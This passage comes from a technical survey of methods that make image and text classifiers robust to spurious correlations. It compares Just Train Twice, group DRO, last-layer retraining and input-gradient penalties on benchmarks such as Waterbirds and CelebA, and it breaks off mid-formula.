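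The method depends on the modified loss. On Colored MNIST with 99% matching colors, it reached 74.0% accuracy, but when the biased network used the ordinary loss, accuracy was only 49.9%, no better than with ordinary training. A network trained with the ordinary loss also partly learns the digits, so its losses no longer distinguish the images with mismatched colors from the rest.

When color matched the label in 99.5% of training images, Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%, averaged over three runs. Group DRO, which was given the color labels, reached 59.7%. On CelebA hair color, accuracy on the groups that contradict the shortcut rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%. Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions. The training photographs showed each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test photographs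 showed it elsewhere. Average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%. The training set had essentially no exceptions to upweight, and the researchers attribute the gain to the extra weight on relatively hard images.

### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* replaces the paired networks with two separate training runs:

1. Train a network with ERM for T epochs, or passes through the data.
2. Collect every training image that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
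3. Train a new network on a dataset in which each image from the error set appears λ times and every other image once.

If T is too large, the network trains until it fits every image, which leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high for T between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range.

If the error set were exactly the 240 minority images, weighting them by λ = 20 would make them equivalent to 4,800 images, against 4,555 others, or 51% of the total weight. Waterbirds would then make up 24% of the weight of images with land backgrounds and 22% of those with water backgrounds, so the background would be almost useless for predicting the type of bird.

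The real error set looked quite different, and the tuned factor was 100. The researchers report how common each group was in it, which gives the approximate counts here:

| Group | Training images | Images in the real error set | Share of weight, ideal set, λ = 20 | Share of weight, real set, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 37% | 13% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 11% | 48% |
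| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 39% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 12% | 16% |

More than half of the images in the error set are of waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. This is probably because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, which biases the first network toward predicting "landbird". Upweighting the error set still reduces the share of training weight on images whose background matches their label from 95% to 61%.

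The waterbirds on water in the error set are useful. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, and the choice of images within each group makes little difference.

| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
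|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO (with training group labels) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Some of that gain probably comes from class balancing. Idrissi and colleagues found that class reweighting, which needs no first model, did about as well on Waterbirds and CelebA, though with different tuning.

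Keeping the error set fixed also matters. When the researchers recomputed it from the final network's errors every 50 epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6%, but recomputing it every 20 epochs gave 72.1%. An older method called CVaR DRO, which at each step trains on the fraction of examples with the highest loss, reached 75.9%. At some points in training, that fraction included only 20% of the waterbirds on land, while the fixed error set held almost 90% of them throughout.

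### When the errors are not minority examples

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for how many of the first model's errors are minority examples. Let ρ be the share of training examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label, and ε the share on which the model's prediction departs from the shortcut. The minority share of the errors is then

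(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For Waterbirds, ρ is 0.95. A model that always follows the background (ε = 0) makes errors only on minority images. Minority images make up 72% of the errors at ε = 0.02, 50% at 0.05, and 32% at 0.10. The share falls quickly even at small ε because the majority is 19 times as large as the minority.

Some of the other errors are on images that are merely hard, such as a bird half hidden by branches. Their effect depends on the dataset. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained networks on only the 10% of images with the highest error scores. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy to 88.1%, from 81.2% for class-balanced ERM on all the images. On MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by their surroundings, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 35.2%, and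 on a version of UrbanCars from 66.0% to 28.5%. Discarding the other 90% is harsher than upweighting an error set, but the results show that a high error score does not reliably identify a minority example.

Mislabeled images are a worse problem. Suppose 10% of the Waterbirds labels are wrong and the first model follows the background perfectly. It misclassifies the 216 minority images whose labels are still correct, plus about 456 majority images whose labels are wrong. (The wrong labels on the other 24 minority images match the background, so the model's predictions agree with them.) Only a third of the error set is useful, and with λ = 20 the mislabeled images in it receive 52% of the total weight in training the second network.

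*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) found that 10% label noise impairs methods that rely on a first model's mistakes on Waterbirds and CelebA. It proposes upweighting the images the first model is uncertain about instead. If a landbird in a forest is mislabeled as a waterbird, the model can still be confident that it is a landbird, so the image has a high loss but low uncertainty. The paper proves that, in a simplified linear setting, wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples than in the data overall, but not among the most uncertain examples. For neural networks, the first model must neither memorize the wrong labels nor be overconfident, so the method adds a noise-resistant loss, a penalty on overconfidence and a Bayesian neural network.

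### Inferring groups from a biased model

Other methods use the biased model to reconstruct something like the missing group labels. EIIL, introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020), uses a reference model, usually trained with ERM, to divide the training examples into two environments. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, it did well or badly depending on which cue was spurious.

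EIIL divides the training examples into two environments by considering how the loss would change if the reference model's output scores were multiplied by a constant. A larger constant makes the model more confident, which lowers the loss on examples it classifies correctly and raises it on examples it gets wrong. EIIL looks for the division that makes the loss in each environment change most steeply as the constant moves away from 1. If the reference model uses only the shortcut, the best division separates the examples that follow the shortcut from those that contradict it. EIIL then trains a new model on the two environments with invariant risk minimization or group DRO. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points over ERM. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the division is not guaranteed to be the best one when the reference model uses both core and spurious features.

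*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) changes the feature extractor more directly. It trains a second network with a contrastive loss that pulls together the feature vectors of same-class examples for which the ERM model made different predictions, such as waterbirds on water and on land. The loss also pushes apart the feature vectors of examples from different classes for which the model made the same prediction. Garg and colleagues list the method's worst-group accuracy as 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, where it beats Just Train Twice by almost 8 points.

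A third approach is clustering. GEORGE clusters the feature vectors of an ERM model within each class and uses the clusters as the groups for group DRO. It reaches 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA in the same table. SPARE clusters a network's outputs after the first epoch or two, before the network has memorized the exceptions.

### The group labels used for tuning

All the results for Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice in the table of four benchmarks depend on group labels in the validation set. The researchers tried many settings and kept those with the best worst-group validation accuracy. In *Just Train Twice*, they also measured what happened when they chose the settings by average validation accuracy, and Lee and colleagues reprint the numbers:

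| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

Without group labels for tuning, Just Train Twice is about as good as ERM with standard settings in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues (60.0% and 41.1%), and Learning from Failure is considerably worse. Tuning for average accuracy typically selected a weaker L2 penalty and longer training, and upweighting loses its effect under those conditions. The Waterbirds test even favored the two methods, because its validation set was balanced.

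The labeled set can be small. On CelebA, Just Train Twice kept its full accuracy with 993 validation images. On Waterbirds, it reached 86.9% with 119 images but 76.0% with about 60, of which six or seven would be waterbirds on land. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found a similar limit in a related problem, learning predictors for many overlapping groups. Over 20 runs with 260 training points each, tuning for the worst group was so noisy that tuning for overall loss was often more reliable.

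Papers still differ in whether they count group labels used for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's final checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. Using these labels for validation can have a large effect. Garg and colleagues list EIIL at 87.3% on Waterbirds with validation group labels, while Fazla and Hashemi list it at 77.2% without them. Both papers took their figures from earlier papers, so tuning with group labels may not explain the whole difference.

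### Detection and tuning without labels in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have made more progress on finding minority examples than on choosing settings without labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the training data by how much closer each example's features are to its own class average than to the other class's average. It trains the feature extractor without group labels but uses a labeled validation set to refit the last layer and select the model. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method using the same labels. The real datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

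*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses distances to class averages. It treats an example as a minority example if its features lie closer to the average of another class, then adjusts the features to remove what distinguishes the two groups within each class. On four image and text tasks and one medical dataset, the method gained about 20 points over ERM on average. In the paper's mathematical model, the separation works if (2ρ − 1)B² is greater than 1, where B is the strength of the shortcut in the features relative to the core feature. With ρ = 0.95, the shortcut has to be at least 5% stronger than the core feature. A weaker shortcut can still cause errors without separating the groups.

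Just Train Twice has to stop its first network at the right epoch. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids that choice by training a network until it fits the data, then blurring each training image and flagging those whose predicted label changes. Blur should change predictions more easily for memorized images than for images that follow a general rule. On Waterbirds, this method flagged 70% of the minority images, 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Because the majority is so large, only 169 of the 462 flagged images were minority images. Rebalancing with these flags still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true labels. Kumar tested only one dataset, one random seed and one amount of blur.

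Fazla and Hashemi try to distinguish images in which the bird is hard to recognize from images in which the background is misleading. They train a biased network by repeatedly upweighting the images with the lowest loss, then freeze it and add the logarithm of its predicted probabilities to the scores of a second network during training. Relying on the shortcut then does little to lower the second network's loss, so its losses mainly reflect how hard the core feature is. They use both networks' losses to select 10% of the training images, and train an ordinary network on those. They tested this on four image datasets with three seeds each, and list the method as using no group labels for training or validation. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% on Waterbirds, 83.4% on Colored MNIST, 79.4% on MetaShift and 84.3% on UrbanCars, between 6 and 27 points above class-balanced ERM. On Waterbirds, training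 on a random subset of the same size, balanced using the true labels, gave 92.7%.

Garg and colleagues address the tuning problem most directly. Their network first learns the classes, then splits each class into an "easy" branch for training images it classified correctly and a "hard" branch for its errors, and it can repeat the split. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. To choose settings, the researchers group the validation images by assigned branch, compute the accuracy in each branch and use the lowest as the score. This pseudo-worst-group accuracy needs only class labels.

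With five seeds, the method reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, above the published figures for Just Train Twice and below those for group DRO. It reached 72.9% on Colored MNIST, where ERM scored zero. It did about as well as ERM on the other two benchmarks, a skin-lesion dataset and a version of MNIST with few eights. The tuning on Waterbirds again benefited from the balanced validation set. Garg and colleagues also warn that the branches won't isolate a minority whose features are easy to learn, and that the proxy can stop the splitting too early.

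Label-free methods can get within a few points of group DRO on the image benchmarks where one shortcut dominates. *SAGE* (2026) lists another such method, DISC, at 88.7% on Waterbirds with no group labels, compared with 89.9% for group DRO. But upweighting also fails when the shortcut is completely correlated with the label. Just Train Twice did no better than random guessing when Lee and colleagues trained it on completely correlated MNIST–CIFAR images.

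## Has the network already learned the features it ignores?

Group DRO and Just Train Twice train a whole network to correct its reliance on the shortcut. Most of that computation is unnecessary if the feature extractor already represents the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues used **Deep Feature Reweighting** (DFR) to test whether it does. DFR keeps the extractor of an ordinary ERM network and fits a new last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

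### Refitting the last layer

The method has five steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the whole training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it. Run each image of a held-out set through the frozen part to get its feature vector, and rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset of the held-out set by keeping all of the smallest group and an equal number of random images from each of the others.
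4. Fit a logistic regression on these vectors with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different random subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes, step 4 minimizes

average over i of log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·z_i + b))) + λ(|w_1| + … + |w_d|)

where z_i is the feature vector of image i, y_i is its label (+1 or −1), w and b make up the new last layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

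The L1 penalty matters because there is so little data. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so a subset balanced across the four groups has 532, while a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image. With more weights than examples, many different classifiers fit the subset perfectly. The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it. Averaging the fits from several subsets also helps, because each subset leaves out most of the majority images. On CelebA, a single fit reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%.

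Only λ needs tuning, and the refit takes minutes on one GPU even with 1.2 million images. On the four standard benchmarks, DFR's scores ranged from 3 points below to 1.5 points above the published results for group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

### Removing the background

That result suggests that ERM networks represent the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also checked this directly by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of correlation between bird type and background, then testing them on the same birds against a plain grey background.

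| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, original test images (%) | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network that had never seen a minority image recognized the birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. Reacting only to the grey would have put every image in the same class, and the network would have scored zero on the other class. The researchers also found that the network's score for a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two cues therefore contribute almost independently, and a misleading background outweighs the bird.

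A network trained only on grey backgrounds (last row of the table) had no background shortcut to learn, yet it scored just 75.2% on the original images. The usual metric may therefore mislead, since some errors on minority images could come from unfamiliar clutter behind the bird rather than from a learned correlation.

Kirichenko and colleagues then reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was similar to before, at 77.4% when bird and background were 95% correlated and 36.1% when they were completely correlated. It rose to about 93% in both cases when the researchers removed the birds. If networks used the background in Waterbirds mainly because it is simpler than the bird, the reversed task should have been clearly easier, so the similar results count against that explanation for this dataset.

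Waterbirds results are also weak evidence of what ERM learns from the training set, because these networks started from ImageNet weights. Refitting the last layer of an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds gave 88.7%, while DFR on a network trained from random weights gave only 53.9%.

### Decoding the joined images

The experiments on joined images avoid this problem because Kirichenko and colleagues trained their networks, small ResNet-20s, from random weights. The upper digit, a zero or a one, was again the shortcut. The lower half defined the label and was a digit (7 or 9), a garment (coat or dress) or a photograph (car or truck).

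Blacking out the upper half is a less reliable test than the grey backgrounds were. A one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so a network that uses only the top half might classify an empty half as a one. Low accuracy would then not show which features the network had learned. The researchers therefore also measured *decoded* accuracy by fitting a logistic regression to the frozen features on group-balanced data.

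On all three datasets, when the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, decoded accuracy nearly matched that of a network trained and tested without the shortcut. The extractor learned features of cars and trucks even when only 1% of the training images contradicted the shortcut.

With complete correlation, the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. Decoding still worked well for digits and garments but failed for photographs of cars and trucks. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the upper digit alone, so that they learned nothing about the lower half, and then refit the last layer on the joined images. These control networks scored 92.5% when the lower half was a digit, 92.1% for garments and 61.4% for photographs, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained on the completely correlated images did clearly better than the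 control only for digits, at 99%. They did about as well as the control for garments and photographs, so there is no sign that they had learned the core feature in those cases. The control probably did well on garments because edge and stroke detectors learned from zeros and ones are good enough to tell a coat from a dress.

These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who tested only complete correlation and looked only at the networks' final outputs. Kirichenko and colleagues confirm that the outputs ignore the complex half in that case. They add that the features may still carry information about it, depending on whether the training set contains any exceptions and how much harder the core feature is than the shortcut. MNIST–CIFAR with complete correlation has no exceptions, and its core feature is much harder than its shortcut, so a new last layer can't help there.

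### Where group DRO's gain comes from

Group DRO might outperform ERM because it learns better features, or only because it learns a better last layer. Izmailov and colleagues separated the two explanations by refitting the last layer in the same way for networks trained with each method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before the refit was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After the refit, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO.

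Group DRO's lead of almost 22 points vanished after the last layer of both networks was refitted on balanced data, so the lead must have come from how group DRO weighted the features. The researchers repeated the comparison on five other datasets, adding group reweighting and class reweighting where the labels allowed. After the refit, no method beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points.

Refitting the last layer did not improve the best of many separate group DRO runs, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. Runs that had trained for too long did badly on the worst group, but refitting largely fixed this, because the extra training had worsened only the last layer's weighting of the features and not the features themselves.

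This helps explain why group DRO needs such strong regularization. On CelebA, regularization improved the last layer of ERM networks without improving the features. Izmailov and colleagues trained these networks with different amounts of weight decay, which is closely related to an L2 penalty. The network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit, about 5 points below the best, and the highest afterward.

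The comparison measures only how well a linear classifier can recover the label from the features, and two networks can score equally on that while differing in other ways. It also lets both networks use group-labeled validation images, which group DRO normally uses only for tuning. Refitting rarely helped on one dataset, a collection of chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and most positive images showed a chest drain, which is a sign of treatment. The original last layers there seemed to weight the features about as well as the refitted ones.

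### Refitting with fewer labels

DFR needs a group label for every image in the refitting set. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace these labels with the network's own errors, as Just Train Twice does, but use images that the network has not trained on. They train with ERM on 80% of the training set and refit the last layer on the other 20%. Each of these held-out images gets a weight proportional to

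β_y × exp(−γp)

where p is the probability the network gives the correct label, γ is a tuned constant, and β_y is one divided by the number of held-out images in the class. With γ = 4.4, an image with p = 0.05 counts about 52 times as much as one of the same class with p = 0.95. The refit also adds a penalty on the squared distance between the new last layer and the old one, which keeps the two similar.

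This network can train to convergence, unlike the first network in Just Train Twice, because memorizing the minority images in one part of the data doesn't make it classify those in the other part correctly. With γ = 4.4 on Waterbirds, the four groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is not far from equal. The whole procedure took 6% longer than ERM, while Just Train Twice took three times as long as ERM.

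The method does worse on CelebA, where it reached 82.0% against 88.3% for DFR. Blond women are the second-worst group and far outnumber blond men, so they receive most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to find the best possible weights from the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. With weights based on the true groups, the same refit reached 86%. Any method that reweights examples by a first model's errors probably has the same limit on this dataset.

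Qiu and colleagues still tune their settings on group-labeled validation images, but they need very few. On Waterbirds, tuning on five images gave nearly the full gain. When DFR was refit on only those five images, it overfit and did worse than ERM.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) compares several ways of choosing the refitting data, using half of each validation set. The first row of the table shows class-balanced ERM on the training and held-out data combined, with no refit.

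| Data for refitting the last layer | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | CivilComments (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Held-out set, unbalanced | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Held-out set, balanced by class | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Examples on which two models disagree | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Held-out set, balanced by group | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

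Refitting on new data is not enough by itself. It helped on Waterbirds, whose validation set has equal numbers of each bird on land and water, and hurt on the other three datasets. Balancing the classes recovered most of the benefit on CivilComments but not on CelebA or MultiNLI, where the smallest groups make up less than 1% of the data.

The fourth row shows selective last-layer finetuning, which picks the held-out examples where the finished network's predicted probabilities differ most from those of a copy saved early in training. A person labels only those examples, as few as 20 in some cases, and the last layer trains on them, starting from its existing weights. LaBonte and colleagues show that examples from the worst groups make up a larger share of the selected examples than of the held-out set.

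Selecting examples on which the two models disagree has an advantage over selecting errors, because it works regardless of which model is more biased. An early model is usually assumed to rely more on the shortcut, but on CivilComments worst-group accuracy falls as training goes on. Selecting the finished network's worst errors gave 62.7% worst-group accuracy there, compared with 79.1% for disagreements. On MultiNLI, errors did slightly better. Random examples were also a strong baseline, with 80.2% on CelebA (with large variation between runs) and 80.5% on CivilComments, so some of the gain comes from gently adjusting the last layer on a few examples, regardless of which ones are chosen. The method also uses a small group-labeled set to choose its settings.

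LaBonte and colleagues also ran an experiment that used no group labels, even for tuning. They trained with class-balanced ERM on 95% of the data, then refit the last layer on the other 5%, again balanced by class. This beat class-balanced ERM on all the data by up to 17 points on three of the four benchmarks, but did worse on MultiNLI. They called the gain a "free lunch" and could not explain it, since both parts of the data had the same group imbalance.

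In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) attribute the benefit of refitting to better group balance. When they controlled for group balance and the amount of data, refitting was no better than ERM. They explain that balancing the classes also partly balances the groups. In CelebA, blond men are 0.9% of the training images, and giving both hair colors equal weight raises their share to 2.9%. The weights that Qiu and colleagues use have the same effect, only stronger. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues had first suspected neural collapse, in which the feature vectors of each class shrink toward a single average during training. The majority would dominate that average, while held-out images would keep their spread and so allow a fairer boundary. They dropped this explanation because the collapse did not appear within the usual number of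 training epochs.

### Changing the features before the refit

Two methods from 2026 also keep the extractor frozen but alter its feature vectors before fitting the last layer. The simpler one is based on the observation that a linear classifier has its own simplicity bias. If a shortcut feature has five times the standard deviation of the core feature, the classifier can get the same change in score from a weight one fifth as large, which makes the L2 penalty one twenty-fifth as large. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that the penalty on using any direction in the feature space is inversely proportional to the variance of the data along it. Largest-margin classifiers are also biased toward high-variance directions.

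Whitening removes this preference by rotating and rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Holstege and colleagues tested it on 1,000 simulated examples with many noise features and a shortcut that was five times as large as the core feature and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Ordinary logistic regression relied on the shortcut and used the noise to memorize the exceptions. After whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. With more noise features, it fell but stayed well above that of ordinary logistic regression. For that harder case, the paper derives the weights that a largest-margin classifier approaches on whitened data. With the simulation's settings, and counting the shortcut at its full size, these weights are about 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the shortcut.

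Whitening can also inflate directions that are almost entirely noise, so the researchers use a corrected estimate of the variances. They report gains on standard benchmarks, including when they add whitening to DFR. The method needs no group labels, but it assumes that the shortcut is the feature with the larger variance. According to Lin and colleagues' argument, some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

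The second method edits training examples. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, take the frozen feature vectors of a small class-balanced set of training images, 16 per class on Waterbirds, and treat the numbers in them as adjustable. They also collect the validation images on which the current last layer has the highest loss. The algorithm then alternates between two levels:

- In the inner loop, the last layer takes 10 or 15 gradient steps on the adjustable vectors.
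- In the outer loop, the algorithm measures the resulting layer's loss on the hard validation images and traces it back through those steps to see how each vector should change to lower it.

The edited vectors become training examples that correct the last layer's current mistakes. The researchers fed some of them to an image generator and got pictures of waterbirds with the background changed from water to land, the kind of image the training set lacks. The method used group labels only for tuning, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was less than a percentage point above DFR's.

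On MetaShift, the difference was larger, at 77.2% against 72.8%. The training images in this version show cats on sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, while all 81 validation images, like the test images, show the animals with shelves. This is too little data for DFR to refit reliably. The new method uses the same 81 images less directly, but it still depends on labeled examples from the conditions in which the network will be used.

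### What a refit leaves behind

Higher worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network has stopped using the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, 46% of the benign cases had colored patches stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. To create the missing group for validation and testing, they pasted patches onto images of malignant lesions.

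| Group | Accuracy with ERM (%) | Accuracy after the refit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The group that did worst under ERM gained 21 points, but benign lesions without a patch lost almost 17 and became the new worst group. Le and colleagues' heatmaps of what drives the predictions showed that in some images the refitted model still responded to the patch, though less than to the lesion. Some individual features responded to patches or skin, some to lesions, and some to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one. The refit had set 96% of the weights to zero, including those of features that respond only to patches, but it kept some of the mixed features, which a last layer can only scale as a whole.

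Le and colleagues caution that heatmaps may be inaccurate and that one dataset is not conclusive. The accuracies in the table also give reason to doubt that the ERM network took a patch as strong evidence of a benign lesion, since it did no worse on malignant images with patches than on those without. Its low accuracy on malignant lesions may have more to do with benign images outnumbering malignant ones by more than seven to one. After the refit, accuracy on malignant lesions was 13 points higher with a patch than without. This may be because the patches on malignant images were pasted on, while those on benign images were real. The refit could have learned to tell them apart, in which case the refitting data introduced a new shortcut.

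Experiments on texture show more clearly the limits of retraining only the last layer. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognize objects by texture. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on images in which shape and texture conflict, and it classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. After they retrained its last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with the original textures removed, the share rose to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on Stylized ImageNet classified by shape 81.4% of the time, so retraining the last layer closed about a fifth of the gap. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%.

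Retraining more of the network takes more data than a small balanced set provides. On CelebA, retraining the last block of layers from scratch on the balanced validation data gave 83.0%, compared with 88.3% for retraining the last layer alone. On Waterbirds, retraining every layer gave 35.6%. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) instead leave every layer unchanged and fit the new classifier on features selected from all of them. They argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and they report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. An earlier layer might also separate cues that a later one has mixed, as in the skin images.

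### Where the refitting data come from

A refit needs examples that contradict the shortcut, and it works best when the extractor has not trained on them. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced subset from the training set instead of the validation set, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments. The extractor had already fitted the minority examples in the training set, so their feature vectors no longer resembled those of new examples from the same groups.

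People with only one group-labeled training set can get around this by leaving the minority examples out of the first stage and saving them for the refit. On CelebA, this raised accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0%, even though the extractor was trained without any images of blond men. On CivilComments, the refit raised the accuracy of the network trained without minority groups from 8.4% to 66.5%.

Collecting such examples takes much less work than labeling a whole training set, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labeled data for tuning should also use it for fitting. But collecting them requires knowing what the shortcut is, or at least having labeled data in which it sometimes fails. If every available image of a cow shows grass and every image of a camel shows sand, nobody can build a balanced set, and logistic regression on the frozen features is subject to the same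 ambiguity as the original network.

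## Can a penalty on input gradients make models rely on different cues?

Even if every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand, an engineer could train two models, one that relies on the animal and one that relies on the ground, and decide later which to keep. Independently trained networks all settle on the simplest cue, so the loss must include a term that penalizes the models for using the same one. Computing that term requires a measure of which cue each model uses, and the input gradient is one candidate.

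### What an input gradient shows

An input gradient is the derivative of a model's output with respect to each number in its input. For an image, it has one entry per pixel. A large entry means a small change to that pixel would change the output a lot, and a zero entry means such a change would have no effect. For a linear model with the score w·x, the input gradient is the weight vector w for every input, but for a neural network it varies from image to image.

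Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used input gradients to detect and correct a shortcut. They added a grey patch to a corner of each MNIST digit. In the training images, the shade of the patch depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. A small network reached 55% accuracy on the test images, compared with 96% on ordinary MNIST. Its input gradients showed that it was using the patch, and penalizing the gradients at the patch's pixels corrected this.

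Gradients describe only the effect of small input changes, which barely alter the output probability when a model is very confident. The gradient can therefore be close to zero even at pixels the model relies on, so the researchers penalized the gradient of the log probability, which varies less with confidence.

This penalty works only if someone marks the patch. For cases where nobody can, the same paper proposes training models one after another, each with a penalty on its gradients at the pixels where earlier models had their largest gradients. The method was tested on tiny images that could be classified by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The first network learned the corner rule and the second learned the top-row rule. The third did no better than guessing, since no rule was left. However, if the first model uses every cue, the second has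 none left to use.

### Training the models together

Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, avoided this problem by training all the models at the same time. They call two models locally independent if tiny random changes to an input move the two outputs independently of each other. For Gaussian changes, the correlation between the two movements equals the cosine of the angle between the models' input gradients. Local independence therefore means that the gradients are orthogonal, or at right angles. The training loss adds up the models' ordinary losses and, for each pair of models, adds

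λ × the average over training inputs x of cos²(∇f_a(x), ∇f_b(x))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared cosine is 0 for orthogonal gradients and 1 for parallel ones.

In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) tested such models as an ensemble on five small tabular datasets. They trained on the half of each dataset nearest its center and tested on points from the outer half. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Using these models instead of an ensemble of ordinary networks raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.96 on one dataset, from 0.92 to 0.96 on another, and by at most 0.01 on the other three.

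The researchers also tested the penalty on predicting deaths in intensive care. With 1,000 training examples, it raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711, but with the full dataset of about a million hospital visits it made no difference. They suggest that the penalty has more effect on small or selectively sampled datasets because more rules fit the data. The separate models were also useful to clinicians. Ordinary networks associated high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, with a slightly lower risk of death, while one of the diversified models had learned the expected association with a higher risk.

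### The objective and the argument for it

Teney and colleagues developed a very similar method without knowing of the two later papers by Ross's group, and aimed it at simplicity bias. They train n models to minimize

Σ_i R(g_i) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σ_k ∇g_i(h_k) · ∇g_j(h_k)

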